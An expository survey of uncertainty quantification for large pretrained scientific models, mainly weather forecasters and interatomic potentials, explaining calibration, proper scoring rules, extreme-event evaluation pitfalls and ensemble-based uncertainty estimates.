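# Uncertainty Quantification for Large Pretrained Models in High-Stakes Scientific Decisions

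## What an uncertainty estimate is and what a decision needs from it

Uncertainty quantification adds to a prediction a measure of how wrong it could be, such as an error bar around a temperature or a probability beside a diagnosis. Statisticians have long done this for small models whose assumptions can be listed on a page. Scientists now also rely on foundation models, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as large neural networks first trained on massive, varied data (pretraining) and then adapted to many tasks.

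One example is Aurora, a global weather model from Microsoft Research, described in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma et al., 2024). It uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, then uses each prediction as the next input to forecast up to ten days ahead. Its developers pretrained it on more than a million hours of Earth system data, then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclones and high-resolution weather.

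In chemistry and materials science, the counterpart is the universal interatomic potential, a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them for almost any mix of elements. It is trained on many quantum-mechanical calculations and then replaces them using far less computation, for instance to check whether a proposed battery material would remain stable at high temperature. A third case is a language model that a researcher asks which of two explanations better fits a set of results. It answers in fluent text, usually without an error bar.

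### Why a best guess is not enough

Aurora, in its original form, produces one forecast from one starting state. Four days before Typhoon Doksuri struck in 2023, Aurora correctly predicted landfall in the northern Philippines, while official predictions placed the storm off the coast of Taiwan. But a single track doesn't show how likely the storm is to go somewhere else, which a harbour master in Taiwan would have wanted to know.

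A better model would not eliminate this problem. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that weather observations are partial and the physics is nonlinear, so unobserved details can greatly change the outcome. They add that machine-learning models that produce a single forecast typically predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm will pass either north or south of an island, the average is a direct hit, which may be the least likely outcome.

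Meteorologists study the consequences with the cost-loss model. Protection costs C whether or not the event occurs. Going unprotected costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event and L is the loss if it strikes an unprotected site. One should therefore protect when p exceeds C/L. With a protection cost of 1 and a loss of 10, the threshold is 0.1. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* gives the same rule, and adds that the user of a single forecast cannot choose a threshold and can only act when the forecast contains the event. At a 20% chance, the most likely outcome is no event, so a user who acts on that outcome stays unprotected and loses 2 on average, whereas protection would have cost 1.

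A wrong probability can cause the same loss. Suppose a model gives 5% on days when the event actually follows 20% of the time. Since 5% is below the threshold, the site's owner does nothing and expects to lose 200 over 100 such days, whereas protecting every day would cost 100. The expected loss is again 2 per day instead of 1. If the model had given 12%, the probability would still have been wrong, but the owner would have protected the site anyway, so the error would not have increased the loss.

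Overestimating the probability here wastes at most 1 per decision, while underestimating it can waste up to 9. The threshold for acting also differs a lot between users. A road crew that can spend $4,000 on overtime to avert $1 million of disruption should act once the probability of disruption reaches 0.4%. Checking whether events that a model gives a 0.4% probability happen 0.4% of the time takes a very large number of past cases.

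In *Predictability and Economic Value*, Richardson names two apparent deficiencies of the cost-loss model: it assumes that consequences can be put into numbers, and that the user cares only about the long-run average. The second assumption fits a utility company better than a town that a single flood could ruin. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds losses that build on one another and users who lose trust after repeated false alarms, and finds that a forecast's value is highly sensitive to such assumptions. Even with these complications, a decision still needs probabilities that are accurate near the point where the best action changes.

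### The basic terms

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all possible outcomes, such as 70% no rain, 20% light rain, and 10% heavy rain. A model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a system that reads eye scans. If it is calibrated, eight out of ten retinas with a score of 80% are diseased. They also note that a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, although a best-guess classifier would label both healthy.

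Coverage is the corresponding idea for intervals. If a model issues 95% ranges for the day's maximum temperature, the true maximum should fall inside the range on 95 days out of 100. Sharpness is the narrowness of the distribution, so 83–85°F is sharper than 82–88°F. Neither calibration nor sharpness is enough alone. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasters therefore use scoring formulas that reward both.

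Average coverage can also hide failures. Consider a weather forecast for a place where one day in ten is stormy. If its intervals contain the truth 99% of the time on ordinary days but only 59% of the time on stormy days, which are the days people need the forecast for, they still have 95% coverage overall.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Rudner and Toner's example is a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that then has to drive through a Boston winter.

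A number can look like a probability without being one. A classifier's scores add up to one by construction, and Rudner and Toner observe that classifiers are trained to produce correct answers, not calibrated scores. A zip-code reader given a picture of a squashed bug must still divide its score among the ten digits.

People can also compute a sound uncertainty estimate for one quantity and use it to support a conclusion about another. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) calls this "construct drift". For example, someone might treat a 95% interval for the next measurement as if it were a 95% interval for the physical constant being measured.

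### Where the errors come from

The oldest division is between chance and ignorance. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the quantity itself, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. If θ stands for the unknown settings of the model, x for the input and y for the outcome, the variance of a prediction splits as follows:

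Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the average of the noise variances that the plausible models predict. The second, the epistemic part, is the variance of their mean predictions. If two equally plausible models forecast 20°C and 24°C, each with a standard deviation of 1°C, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 4. The total variance is 5, which is a standard deviation of about 2.2°C.

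Epistemic uncertainty has several causes, which need different remedies. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates three: the randomness of a particular training run, which better optimisation helps with; the limits of a particular dataset, which more data helps with; and a type of model that cannot represent the truth however much data it gets, which only a different model helps with. The paper also classes distribution shift as epistemic, but notes that whether an uncertainty estimate rises under shift depends on the method, because most methods are calibrated only for data like the training data. Shift is better treated separately, because an error bar that was right in the laboratory can become wrong in use without any visible sign.

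Reference error is the gap between physical reality and the calculations or labels that a model learned to match. An interatomic potential can reproduce its quantum-mechanical training calculations perfectly and still give the wrong melting point, because those calculations are approximations. Weather models have the same problem. For air pollution, Bodnar and colleagues used the European Copernicus service's analyses as ground truth, but these are estimates made with the help of a physics-based model. Alet and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they lacked confidence in the rainfall data.

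The reference can also change. Alet and colleagues pretrained their model on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), ERA6 will replace it, with the first parts due towards the end of 2027. An error bar tuned to match ERA5 does not account for errors in ERA5 itself.

### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

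Nearly every paper in the field uses the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", and a growing number criticize them. The mildest criticism is that the boundary between them depends on the model. A coin toss is treated as pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and the uncertainty would then be epistemic. Haußmann and colleagues accept this for coins and dice but not for radioactive decay, which is random by physical law under standard quantum mechanics. Weather is like the coin toss in this respect. Alet and colleagues treat the effects of atmospheric detail missing from their data as aleatoric, but specify that this holds "from the perspective of the model".

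A deeper problem is that researchers define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in incompatible ways. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) counts seven schools of thought. Its example is a model estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, with only two possibilities left: the event always happens, or it never does. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means how many remain. Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. When a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data is collected. One school calls that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while another objects that a curve could.

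*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the field's standard definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that shrinks with more training data, and its standard measure cannot both be right. Suppose all the training data come from situation A, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In situation B the outcome is always the same, but a hidden fact determines whether it is always 0 or always 1. A model that has seen only A has to predict B. The standard measure, the mutual information between the hidden fact and the answer, classes all of the model's uncertainty as epistemic. Yet no amount of data from A reduces that uncertainty, while a single observation from B removes it.

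Young argues that reading "reducible" as "reducible by some data or other" abandons the definition people use in practice, for example when they send a model's most uncertain cases for more sampling of the same kind. The extreme case is artificial, but Young also shows that realistic cases can behave similarly. If only one training example in a million comes from B, the uncertainty doesn't fall much until there are on the order of a million examples. For an interatomic potential trained at ordinary pressures, a few calculations at high pressure may help more than any number of additional calculations at ordinary pressures.

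It is also unclear whether the two parts can be measured separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed pictures of house numbers into the test set. The epistemic estimate rose with the aleatoric one and was not systematically higher for the house numbers, although it should have been. They also show that the disagreement part cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models, so mildly and severely unfamiliar inputs can get similar values. They propose to model the probability of the input itself separately, as a third source of uncertainty.

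The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is still useful in practice. Alet and colleagues built their weather model around it, using random noise inside each network to represent aleatoric uncertainty and four separately trained networks to represent epistemic uncertainty. The spread of the resulting forecasts closely matches their actual error, but this is evidence only that the total uncertainty is right, not that each part is.

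*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) takes what looks like the most useful approach, which is to start from the decision. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. If the loss is squared error, this is the variance. In the cost-loss example, it is the smaller of 1 and 10p, which rises to 1 at the threshold and stays there. The reducible part is how much some specific new data would be expected to lower that figure. Someone who has to act today needs only the total probability. The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty matters to someone who can still wait and pay for another measurement, and who has to decide which one.

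### What is different about foundation models

All of this applies to small models too, but foundation models add other difficulties, starting with training data too broad for anyone to inspect. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI weather models during the South Asian monsoon, lists Aurora's training data as including reconstructions of past weather, several forecast archives, climate simulations and air-pollution data. Language models are trained on a large part of the public internet. When nobody knows what the training data contains, it is hard to tell whether a new case is unlike it or whether a test question was already in it.

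Retraining also takes a lot of computing, and some of the best-known methods need several trained copies of a model. Pretraining one copy of Aurora took about two and a half weeks on 32 high-end graphics processors, so five independent copies would take about twelve weeks on the same machines. Alet and colleagues trained four networks, each of which took 490 chip-days. A large laboratory could manage that much computing, but pretraining a leading language model several times just to get error bars is not realistic. Researchers therefore look for ways to add uncertainty estimates to an existing model. *Xaurora* (2026), for instance, describes small modifications that let Aurora generate many possible forecasts.

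That route requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many companies do not release the weights of their best language models. Outside scientists can send these models questions and read the answers, sometimes with probabilities for individual words, but cannot retrain the models or examine their internal states.

People also use these models for tasks their makers did not plan for. A calibration check on one task is weak evidence about calibration on another, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks to check. Questions put to a language model may also be ambiguous. Kirchhof and colleagues note that this ambiguity looks like irreducible uncertainty until the model asks the user what they meant. A researcher who asks whether a compound is "safe" may mean safe to handle, to swallow or to release into a river, and a single percentage attached to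 the answer does not show which meaning it applies to.

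## How uncertainty estimates are scored

One outcome cannot show that a 30% probability was wrong, so evaluating uncertainty estimates requires many forecasts with known outcomes. It also requires more than one measure, because a forecast can score well on any single measure and still not meet its users' needs.

### Checking probabilities and intervals

A reliability diagram tests probabilities of yes-or-no events. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the probabilities were too high.

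The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total number of forecasts, p_b is the average probability in the bin and o_b is the observed frequency. For a classifier, p_b is usually the model's average confidence in its chosen answers, and o_b is the share of those answers that were right.

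Because the ECE weights bins by size, it can miss errors in rare but important forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of flooding on 900 days and a 60% chance on another 100. Floods follow on 45 of the 900 days and on 30 of the 100. The ECE is only 0.03, although the 60% forecasts were twice as high as they should have been. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If the event happens 10% of the time after forecasts of 2% and also after forecasts of 18%, a bin with equal numbers of both has an error of zero. Small bins can show an error even when the forecasts are correct. If the true probability is 50%, the observed frequency over ten forecasts will differ from it by 0.12 on average, by chance.

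For intervals, the basic measure is coverage, computed here over N outcomes y:

coverage = (1/N) Σ 1{lower ≤ y ≤ upper}

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Trivedi and Nord note that papers on molecular properties often report an ensemble's variance as its uncertainty but rarely test its coverage.

Coverage doesn't account for width, so any method can reach 95% coverage by making its intervals wide enough. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2026) tested several existing ways of adding uncertainty estimates to TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model. On one dataset, the 95% intervals from these methods contained the outcome only 4–34% of the time. Stretching the intervals raised coverage to 93–96%, but made them 1.4 to 2.6 times as wide as those from the paper's own method,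 which had 88% coverage. Which is better depends on whether the user needs the extra coverage enough to accept wider intervals.

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole distribution instead of one interval. For each case, the evaluator computes F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the actual outcome. If the forecast gave an 80% chance of 25°C or less and the temperature was 25°C, the PIT value is 0.8. If the forecasts are calibrated, the histogram of these values is flat between 0 and 1. A U shape means the forecasts were too narrow, because too many outcomes fell in their extremes. A hump in the middle means the forecasts were too wide, and a slope means they were biased. For an ensemble, the equivalent of the PIT value is the number of members that fall below the outcome.

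*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) calls a flat histogram a "fairly weak" notion of calibration because the histogram pools all forecasts. Even a forecaster who issues the long-run distribution every day gets a flat one.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A score for probabilities should not reward forecasters for misstating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The expected penalty is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster does best by saying that rain is impossible.

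Squaring the gap removes the temptation. The result is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

If the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero only when p = q. A score is proper if forecasting the true distribution gives the best expected value, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Under a strictly proper score, always forecasting the long-run average does worse than any forecast that correctly separates rainy days from dry ones.

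The Brier score barely penalizes a model for ignoring rare events. If the true probability is 0.4%, the level at which the road crew should act, a model that always forecasts zero scores on average only 0.000016 worse per forecast than one that gives the true probability. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes this error much more heavily and is infinite if an event occurs after a forecast of zero. Neither score means much without a comparison, because the term q(1 − q), where q is the true probability, is small for rare events and makes them look easy to forecast.

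For a quantity such as temperature, the usual proper score is the CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

For each threshold z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most z?" The CRPS adds these up over all thresholds. It has the same units as the forecast quantity, and for a single-value forecast it is simply the absolute error. There is an equivalent form for ensembles:

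CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between members. If two members forecast 20°C and 24°C and the outcome is 25°C, the first term is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The four possible pairs of draws differ by 0, 4, 4 and 0, so the second term is 1 and the CRPS is 3 − 1 = 2. A single forecast of 22°C, the average of the two members, would have scored 3.

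The score needs a correction for small ensembles because a draw can be paired with itself. The "fair" version leaves those pairs out, so in this example the second term is 2 and the CRPS is 1. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) used it in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* to compare ensembles of 50 to 64 members without favouring the larger ones.

Scoring each place separately also misses how places vary together. A forecast could give the right chance of a heatwave in each of two cities but the wrong chance of heatwaves in both at once, which matters for a power grid that serves both cities. The energy score accounts for this dependence by replacing the absolute differences in the ensemble formula with distances between whole maps. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists proper scores for other kinds of outcome,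 including directions on a circle and whole trajectories.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, point out that the guarantee of honesty strictly applies only to a forecaster who knows the true distribution. Real forecasts are all somewhat wrong, and proper scores differ in which errors they penalize more. In data from a US project that collected Covid-19 forecasts, switching from the logarithmic score to the CRPS moved one team from sixth place to second.

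### How a good score can go with poor coverage

The CRPS penalizes overconfidence only lightly. If outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, a forecast with the right mean but half the right variance has an expected CRPS of 0.578, only 2.5% worse than the perfect forecast's 0.564. But its 90% intervals contain the outcome just 76% of the time. A forecast with double the right variance has a still worse expected CRPS of 0.584, and its 90% intervals contain the outcome 98% of the time. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, stretching a correct forecast by some factor always increases the expected CRPS more than shrinking it by the same factor. The logarithmic score usually penalizes shrinking more.

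A small gain in accuracy can therefore outweigh a serious calibration failure. If a second model made errors 5% smaller but halved its predicted variance, it would score better than a perfectly calibrated rival (0.549 against 0.564), even though its intervals would cover only 76% of outcomes.

In real models, the setting with the best CRPS can be poorly calibrated. Yadav and colleagues added adjustable randomness to ClimaX, a pretrained weather model, and compared the setting with the lowest CRPS to the one they had chosen for calibration. The first setting's CRPS was 11% lower, but its PIT histogram was clearly U-shaped, and its distance from a flat histogram was 0.093, compared with 0.040 for the second. Another method they tested, SWAG, had a CRPS of 167, which is an error term of 172 minus a spread term of only 5. Its ensemble members were nearly identical, yet its CRPS was better than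 that of two methods whose members differed more.

Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, found the same insensitivity when they corrected the intervals of three leading AI-based weather models, which were mostly too narrow. Adjusting the intervals using past errors brought average coverage almost exactly to the target but barely changed the CRPS. Still, a model with a low CRPS is not necessarily overconfident. Wessel and colleagues found that the weather model of Alet and colleagues, which was trained on the CRPS, gave well-calibrated temperature forecasts, even for extreme heat.

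Weather forecasters often add the spread-skill ratio:

spread-skill ratio = √(average ensemble variance) / √(average squared error of the ensemble mean)

A value below 1 usually means that the ensemble is too narrow, and a value above 1 that it is too wide. Since both parts of the ratio are averages, a spread that is too wide on some days can offset one that is too narrow on others. For example, forecast errors at one place might have a standard deviation of 1°C on half the days and 3°C on the other half. A model that reverses these has a spread of 3°C on the easy days and 1°C on the hard ones. The average variance and the average squared error are both 5, so the ratio is still 1. With normally distributed errors, the 90% intervals cover nearly all of the easy days but only 42% of the hard ones, or 71% overall. Grouping the forecasts by their spread and comparing spread with error in each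 group would reveal the problem.

The ratio also does not distinguish a narrow ensemble from a biased one, since either can make the error larger than the spread. Wessel and colleagues found ratios of 0.65 to 0.7 for short-range temperature forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The PIT histogram also showed that the observed temperature was above every member far more often than below every member.

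### Ranking predictions and declining to answer

Sometimes a user only needs to know which predictions to distrust, for instance to choose which simulated materials to check with an expensive calculation. The rank correlation measures this. The evaluator ranks the cases by stated uncertainty u and again by actual error |e|, and takes the ordinary correlation of the two sets of ranks:

ρ = corr(rank(u), rank(|e|))

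In the example of easy and hard days, the backwards model has a rank correlation of about −0.5. A model with exactly the right spread reaches only about +0.5, because its prediction for a hard day is sometimes close by luck, so a value well below 1 doesn't by itself indicate failure. A high value also doesn't show that a model is calibrated, because multiplying every uncertainty by ten leaves the ranks unchanged.

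When answers are either right or wrong, researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Like the rank correlation, the AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties. If a model assigned 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1.

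The risk-coverage curve measures what a model gains by declining to answer when it is unsure. "Coverage" here has a different meaning: it is the share of questions answered, not the share of outcomes inside an interval. For each uncertainty limit τ, the evaluator plots

risk(τ) = wrong answers with u ≤ τ / all answers with u ≤ τ

against the share of questions with u ≤ τ. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 12 of its 20 errors are among its 20 most uncertain answers. If it declines those 20 questions, 8 of the remaining 80 answers are wrong, and the error rate falls from 20% to 10%. Declining 20 questions at random would leave it at 20%, while a perfect ranking would bring it to zero.

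Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a related summary, the prediction-rejection ratio. It uses the area under a curve of precision against the share of answers rejected:

PRR = (area for the method − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

A value of 1 means perfect rejection, and 0 means random rejection. One method, based on a language model's internal attention patterns, scored −0.024 on mathematics questions, no better than random rejection.

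All of these measures require deciding which answers are right, which is hard for free text. Kang and colleagues note that comparing words with a reference answer can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong, while using another language model as the judge introduces that model's biases. The curve also describes only the test questions. If the questions in actual use are harder, the same limit τ may let through many more errors.

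### Average coverage and coverage within a group

Good average coverage can hide poor coverage in one group of patients, just as it hid the stormy days in the earlier example. Suppose a model estimates tumour sizes from 1,000 scans, one per patient, and its 90% intervals contain the true size in exactly 900 of them. Fifty of the patients have a rare type of tumour, and the intervals contain the true size for only 30 of those 50. Coverage is then 60% in the rare group and 870 out of 950, or 91.6%, in everyone else.

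The remedy is to measure coverage separately in each group that matters for the decision. Trivedi and Nord recommend this for physical systems too, for example on each side of a phase boundary in a material. Asch and colleagues mapped coverage across the globe and found that GenCast, an AI weather model, had better temperature coverage over the ocean than over land, while the partly physics-based NeuralGCM had better coverage over land.

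Coverage is hard to judge in small groups. If a model's 90% intervals cover only 60% of 50 cases, the shortfall is far too large to be bad luck. With five cases, a perfectly calibrated model would cover three or fewer about 8% of the time, so an evaluator who checks twenty groups of that size should expect one or two to look this bad by chance. It helps to choose the groups before looking at the results and to report how many cases each contains.

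The groups should also be defined by something known when the forecast is made, such as tumour type or region. Grouping by outcome leads to a different kind of error.

### The trap of selecting cases by their outcome

Evaluating a model on extreme events by looking only at the forecasts that preceded them makes even a perfect forecast look bad.

Let the outcome be Y = X + E, where X and E are independent standard normal variables. The forecaster knows X, but nobody can know E in advance. The best possible forecast is a normal distribution centred on X with a standard deviation of 1. Its 90% interval, X ± 1.645, contains the outcome in 90% of cases, whatever the value of X.

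If forecasts are scored only on the top 5% of outcomes, where Y is above 2.326, the interval contains only about 60% of those outcomes, although no forecaster with the same information could have done better. Outcomes this high usually combine a high X with a high E, so E averages about 1.46 in these cases instead of zero, and the forecasts look much too low. Selecting the top 5% by X instead would leave coverage at 90%.

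The same test makes a bad forecaster look good. A forecaster who adds 1.5 to every forecast covers about 97% of the top 5% of outcomes, but only 56% of all outcomes.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that proper scores fall into this trap as well. In a similar simulation they compared a perfect forecast, a forecast that always gives the long-run distribution, and a deliberately misguided one that adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. Lower scores are better:

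| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Perfect plus 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The misguided forecast gets the best score on the selected cases because dropping the ordinary outcomes removes the penalty for false alarms, which makes always predicting disaster the best strategy. The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. If X explained nearly all of the outcome, the perfect forecast would get the best score even on the selected cases.

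The public often judges forecasts only after an extreme event has happened. Lerch and colleagues mention the Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning of the L'Aquila earthquake. The Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Some technical results need caution for the same reason. Asch and colleagues report lower coverage on days when the actual temperature or rainfall was extreme, but some drop would appear even with perfect forecasts.

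One fix is to set a threshold in advance, such as 35°C, and score every forecast on the probability it gave of exceeding that threshold, for example with the Brier score. False alarms then count because the ordinary days stay in the test. Setting the threshold in advance is not enough by itself. In the example above, coverage among the cases above 2.326 would still be 60% even if that threshold had been set years earlier.

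To score how extreme an event is as well as whether it occurs, evaluators can use the threshold-weighted CRPS:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w(z) can be 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. For an ensemble, this is the same as raising any member or outcome below the threshold to the threshold, then computing the ordinary CRPS. Suppose the threshold is 35°C, the members forecast 33, 36 and 38°C, and the day reaches only 34°C. The members become 35, 36 and 38, the outcome becomes 35, and the score is 0.67. The score penalizes the ensemble for its false alarm, whereas a test limited to hot days would have excluded this day. This score ranks the perfect forecast first again, as the last column of the table shows.

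Calibration checks have a counterpart for extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduced a check with two parts, which Wessel and colleagues write as follows for a threshold t:

P(Y ≥ t) = E[1 − F(t)]

(F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) is uniform between 0 and 1 when Y > t

The first part tests whether extremes happen as often as the forecasts imply, and the second tests whether they are as severe. The second part uses only cases where the outcome exceeds the threshold t, but it avoids the trap because it compares those outcomes with the forecast restricted to values above t. The perfect forecast in the example passes both parts.

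The problem of scoring single-value forecasts of extreme events took longer to solve. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious solution, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provided weighted scores for such forecasts.

None of these methods makes up for a shortage of extreme cases. In the table, the threshold-weighted CRPS barely separates the perfect forecast from the long-run distribution. When Lerch and colleagues simulated statistical tests for choosing between two forecasts, the weighted scores generally did no better than the ordinary logarithmic score at identifying the right one.

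## Estimates from the disagreement of several models or runs

The scores in the previous section require a predictive distribution, but most foundation models give a single answer. The usual workaround is to produce several answers, from several models or from randomized runs of one model, and use how much they differ as a measure of uncertainty.

### Deep ensembles

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. It trains M copies of a network, five by default, on the same data. Each copy starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order. For every input, copy m outputs a mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m², and training minimizes the logarithmic score of that normal distribution:

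loss = ½ log σ_m² + (y − μ_m)² / (2σ_m²)

The second term penalizes a large error combined with a small variance, and the first term penalizes a variance that is large everywhere. The ensemble's combined forecast is

μ = (1/M) Σ μ_m

σ² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ)²

This is the earlier split of the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts, with M trained networks standing in for all the plausible ones.

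Many people skip the noise variance, train the copies on squared error and use only the second term of σ². Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this gave worse uncertainty estimates on a small test problem. They also advise against training each copy on its own random resample of the data, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

The copies disagree because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Those settings tend to give similar answers close to the data and different ones far from it. The spread therefore measures how much an answer depends on the random choices made in training, but not how much it would change with a different training set of the same size. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, count this as one of two gaps in such methods, and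 the other is more serious.

### Errors that all members share

Suppose the error of member m is

e_m = b + δ_m

where b is common to all members and δ_m is a random deviation with variance s². The difference between any two members is δ_1 − δ_2, so b cancels. The spread estimates s² however large b is, while the average squared error of the ensemble mean is b² + s²/M. If five models all forecast about 2°C too warm, with individual deviations of 0.5°C, their spread is 0.5°C and their typical error is 2°C. Fifty such models would have the same spread and almost exactly the same error.

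Ensemble members trained on the same data with the same design can share errors in many ways. For example, they all reproduce the reference error in their training labels.

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, use this decomposition to explain a failure in river forecasting. They trained ten copies of a small recurrent network to predict daily flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. If the true flow behaved like an eleventh copy, the ratio of error to spread would be 1, after correcting for ensemble size. The ratio was 2.1 on the 10% of days with the lowest predicted flow and 4.3 on the 10% with the highest. It reached 18 on days when a river rose above everything in its training record, but those days were selected by their outcome, which is the problem described earlier. Part of the excess over 1 comes from measurement error and chance variation in the flows, since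 these networks have no noise term. But the error grew roughly as the spread to the power of 1.3, so multiplying the spread by a constant would not correct the mismatch.

The same ensemble's spread ranked its errors well. Discarding the 10% of days with the widest spread cut the root-mean-square error on the remaining days by 71%, compared with 86% for a perfect ranking. But discarding the 10% with the highest predicted flow cut it by 65%, so the spread mostly reflected the tendency of large flows to have large errors.

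A learned noise variance partly makes up for errors that the networks share, but it counts them as noise in the data. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on artificial data with a region where the true curve oscillates quickly and there is almost no noise. All the networks smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so their noise variances rose to account for the misses while their disagreement stayed low. The total uncertainty can then be about right, but anyone reading the two parts separately would wrongly conclude that the error was random and that better modelling could not reduce it. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports the same problem in networks that predict particle-scattering amplitudes, where an ensemble could not remove a shared bias and this made its uncertainty estimate miscalibrated. The noise variance is also fitted only to errors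 on training inputs, so there is little reason to trust it on unfamiliar ones.

### Sharing a backbone, or borrowing other people's models

An ensemble needs less computation if it repeats only the last part of the network. The members share the earlier layers, called the backbone, and each has its own output layers, called a head. Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, split the final layer of a molecular model into 64 heads and trained the mean and variance of their outputs on the logarithmic score. They estimated that this takes about as much computation as one extra hidden layer. When they started from a pretrained model, they froze everything except the new final layer.

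Heads that work from identical features tend to agree, so they have to be made to differ. Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, compared two ways of doing this with eight heads. Training each head on a random 80% of the data gave slightly more accurate predictions, but the heads disagreed less, so their disagreement needed a larger correction factor. When each head was instead trained on a separate eighth of the data, the disagreement was closer to that of eight independent networks. Those networks had almost eight times as many trainable parameters and were more accurate, but their disagreement tracked errors in the forces on atoms only slightly better. To add heads to a pretrained interatomic potential, Beck and colleagues trained only the heads, on 5% of the original training data, and lost little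 accuracy.

The drawback of a shared backbone is that b, in the decomposition above, includes every error the backbone makes. If the backbone maps two different materials to nearly the same features, each head will give nearly the same answer for both materials, and the heads will agree with one another.

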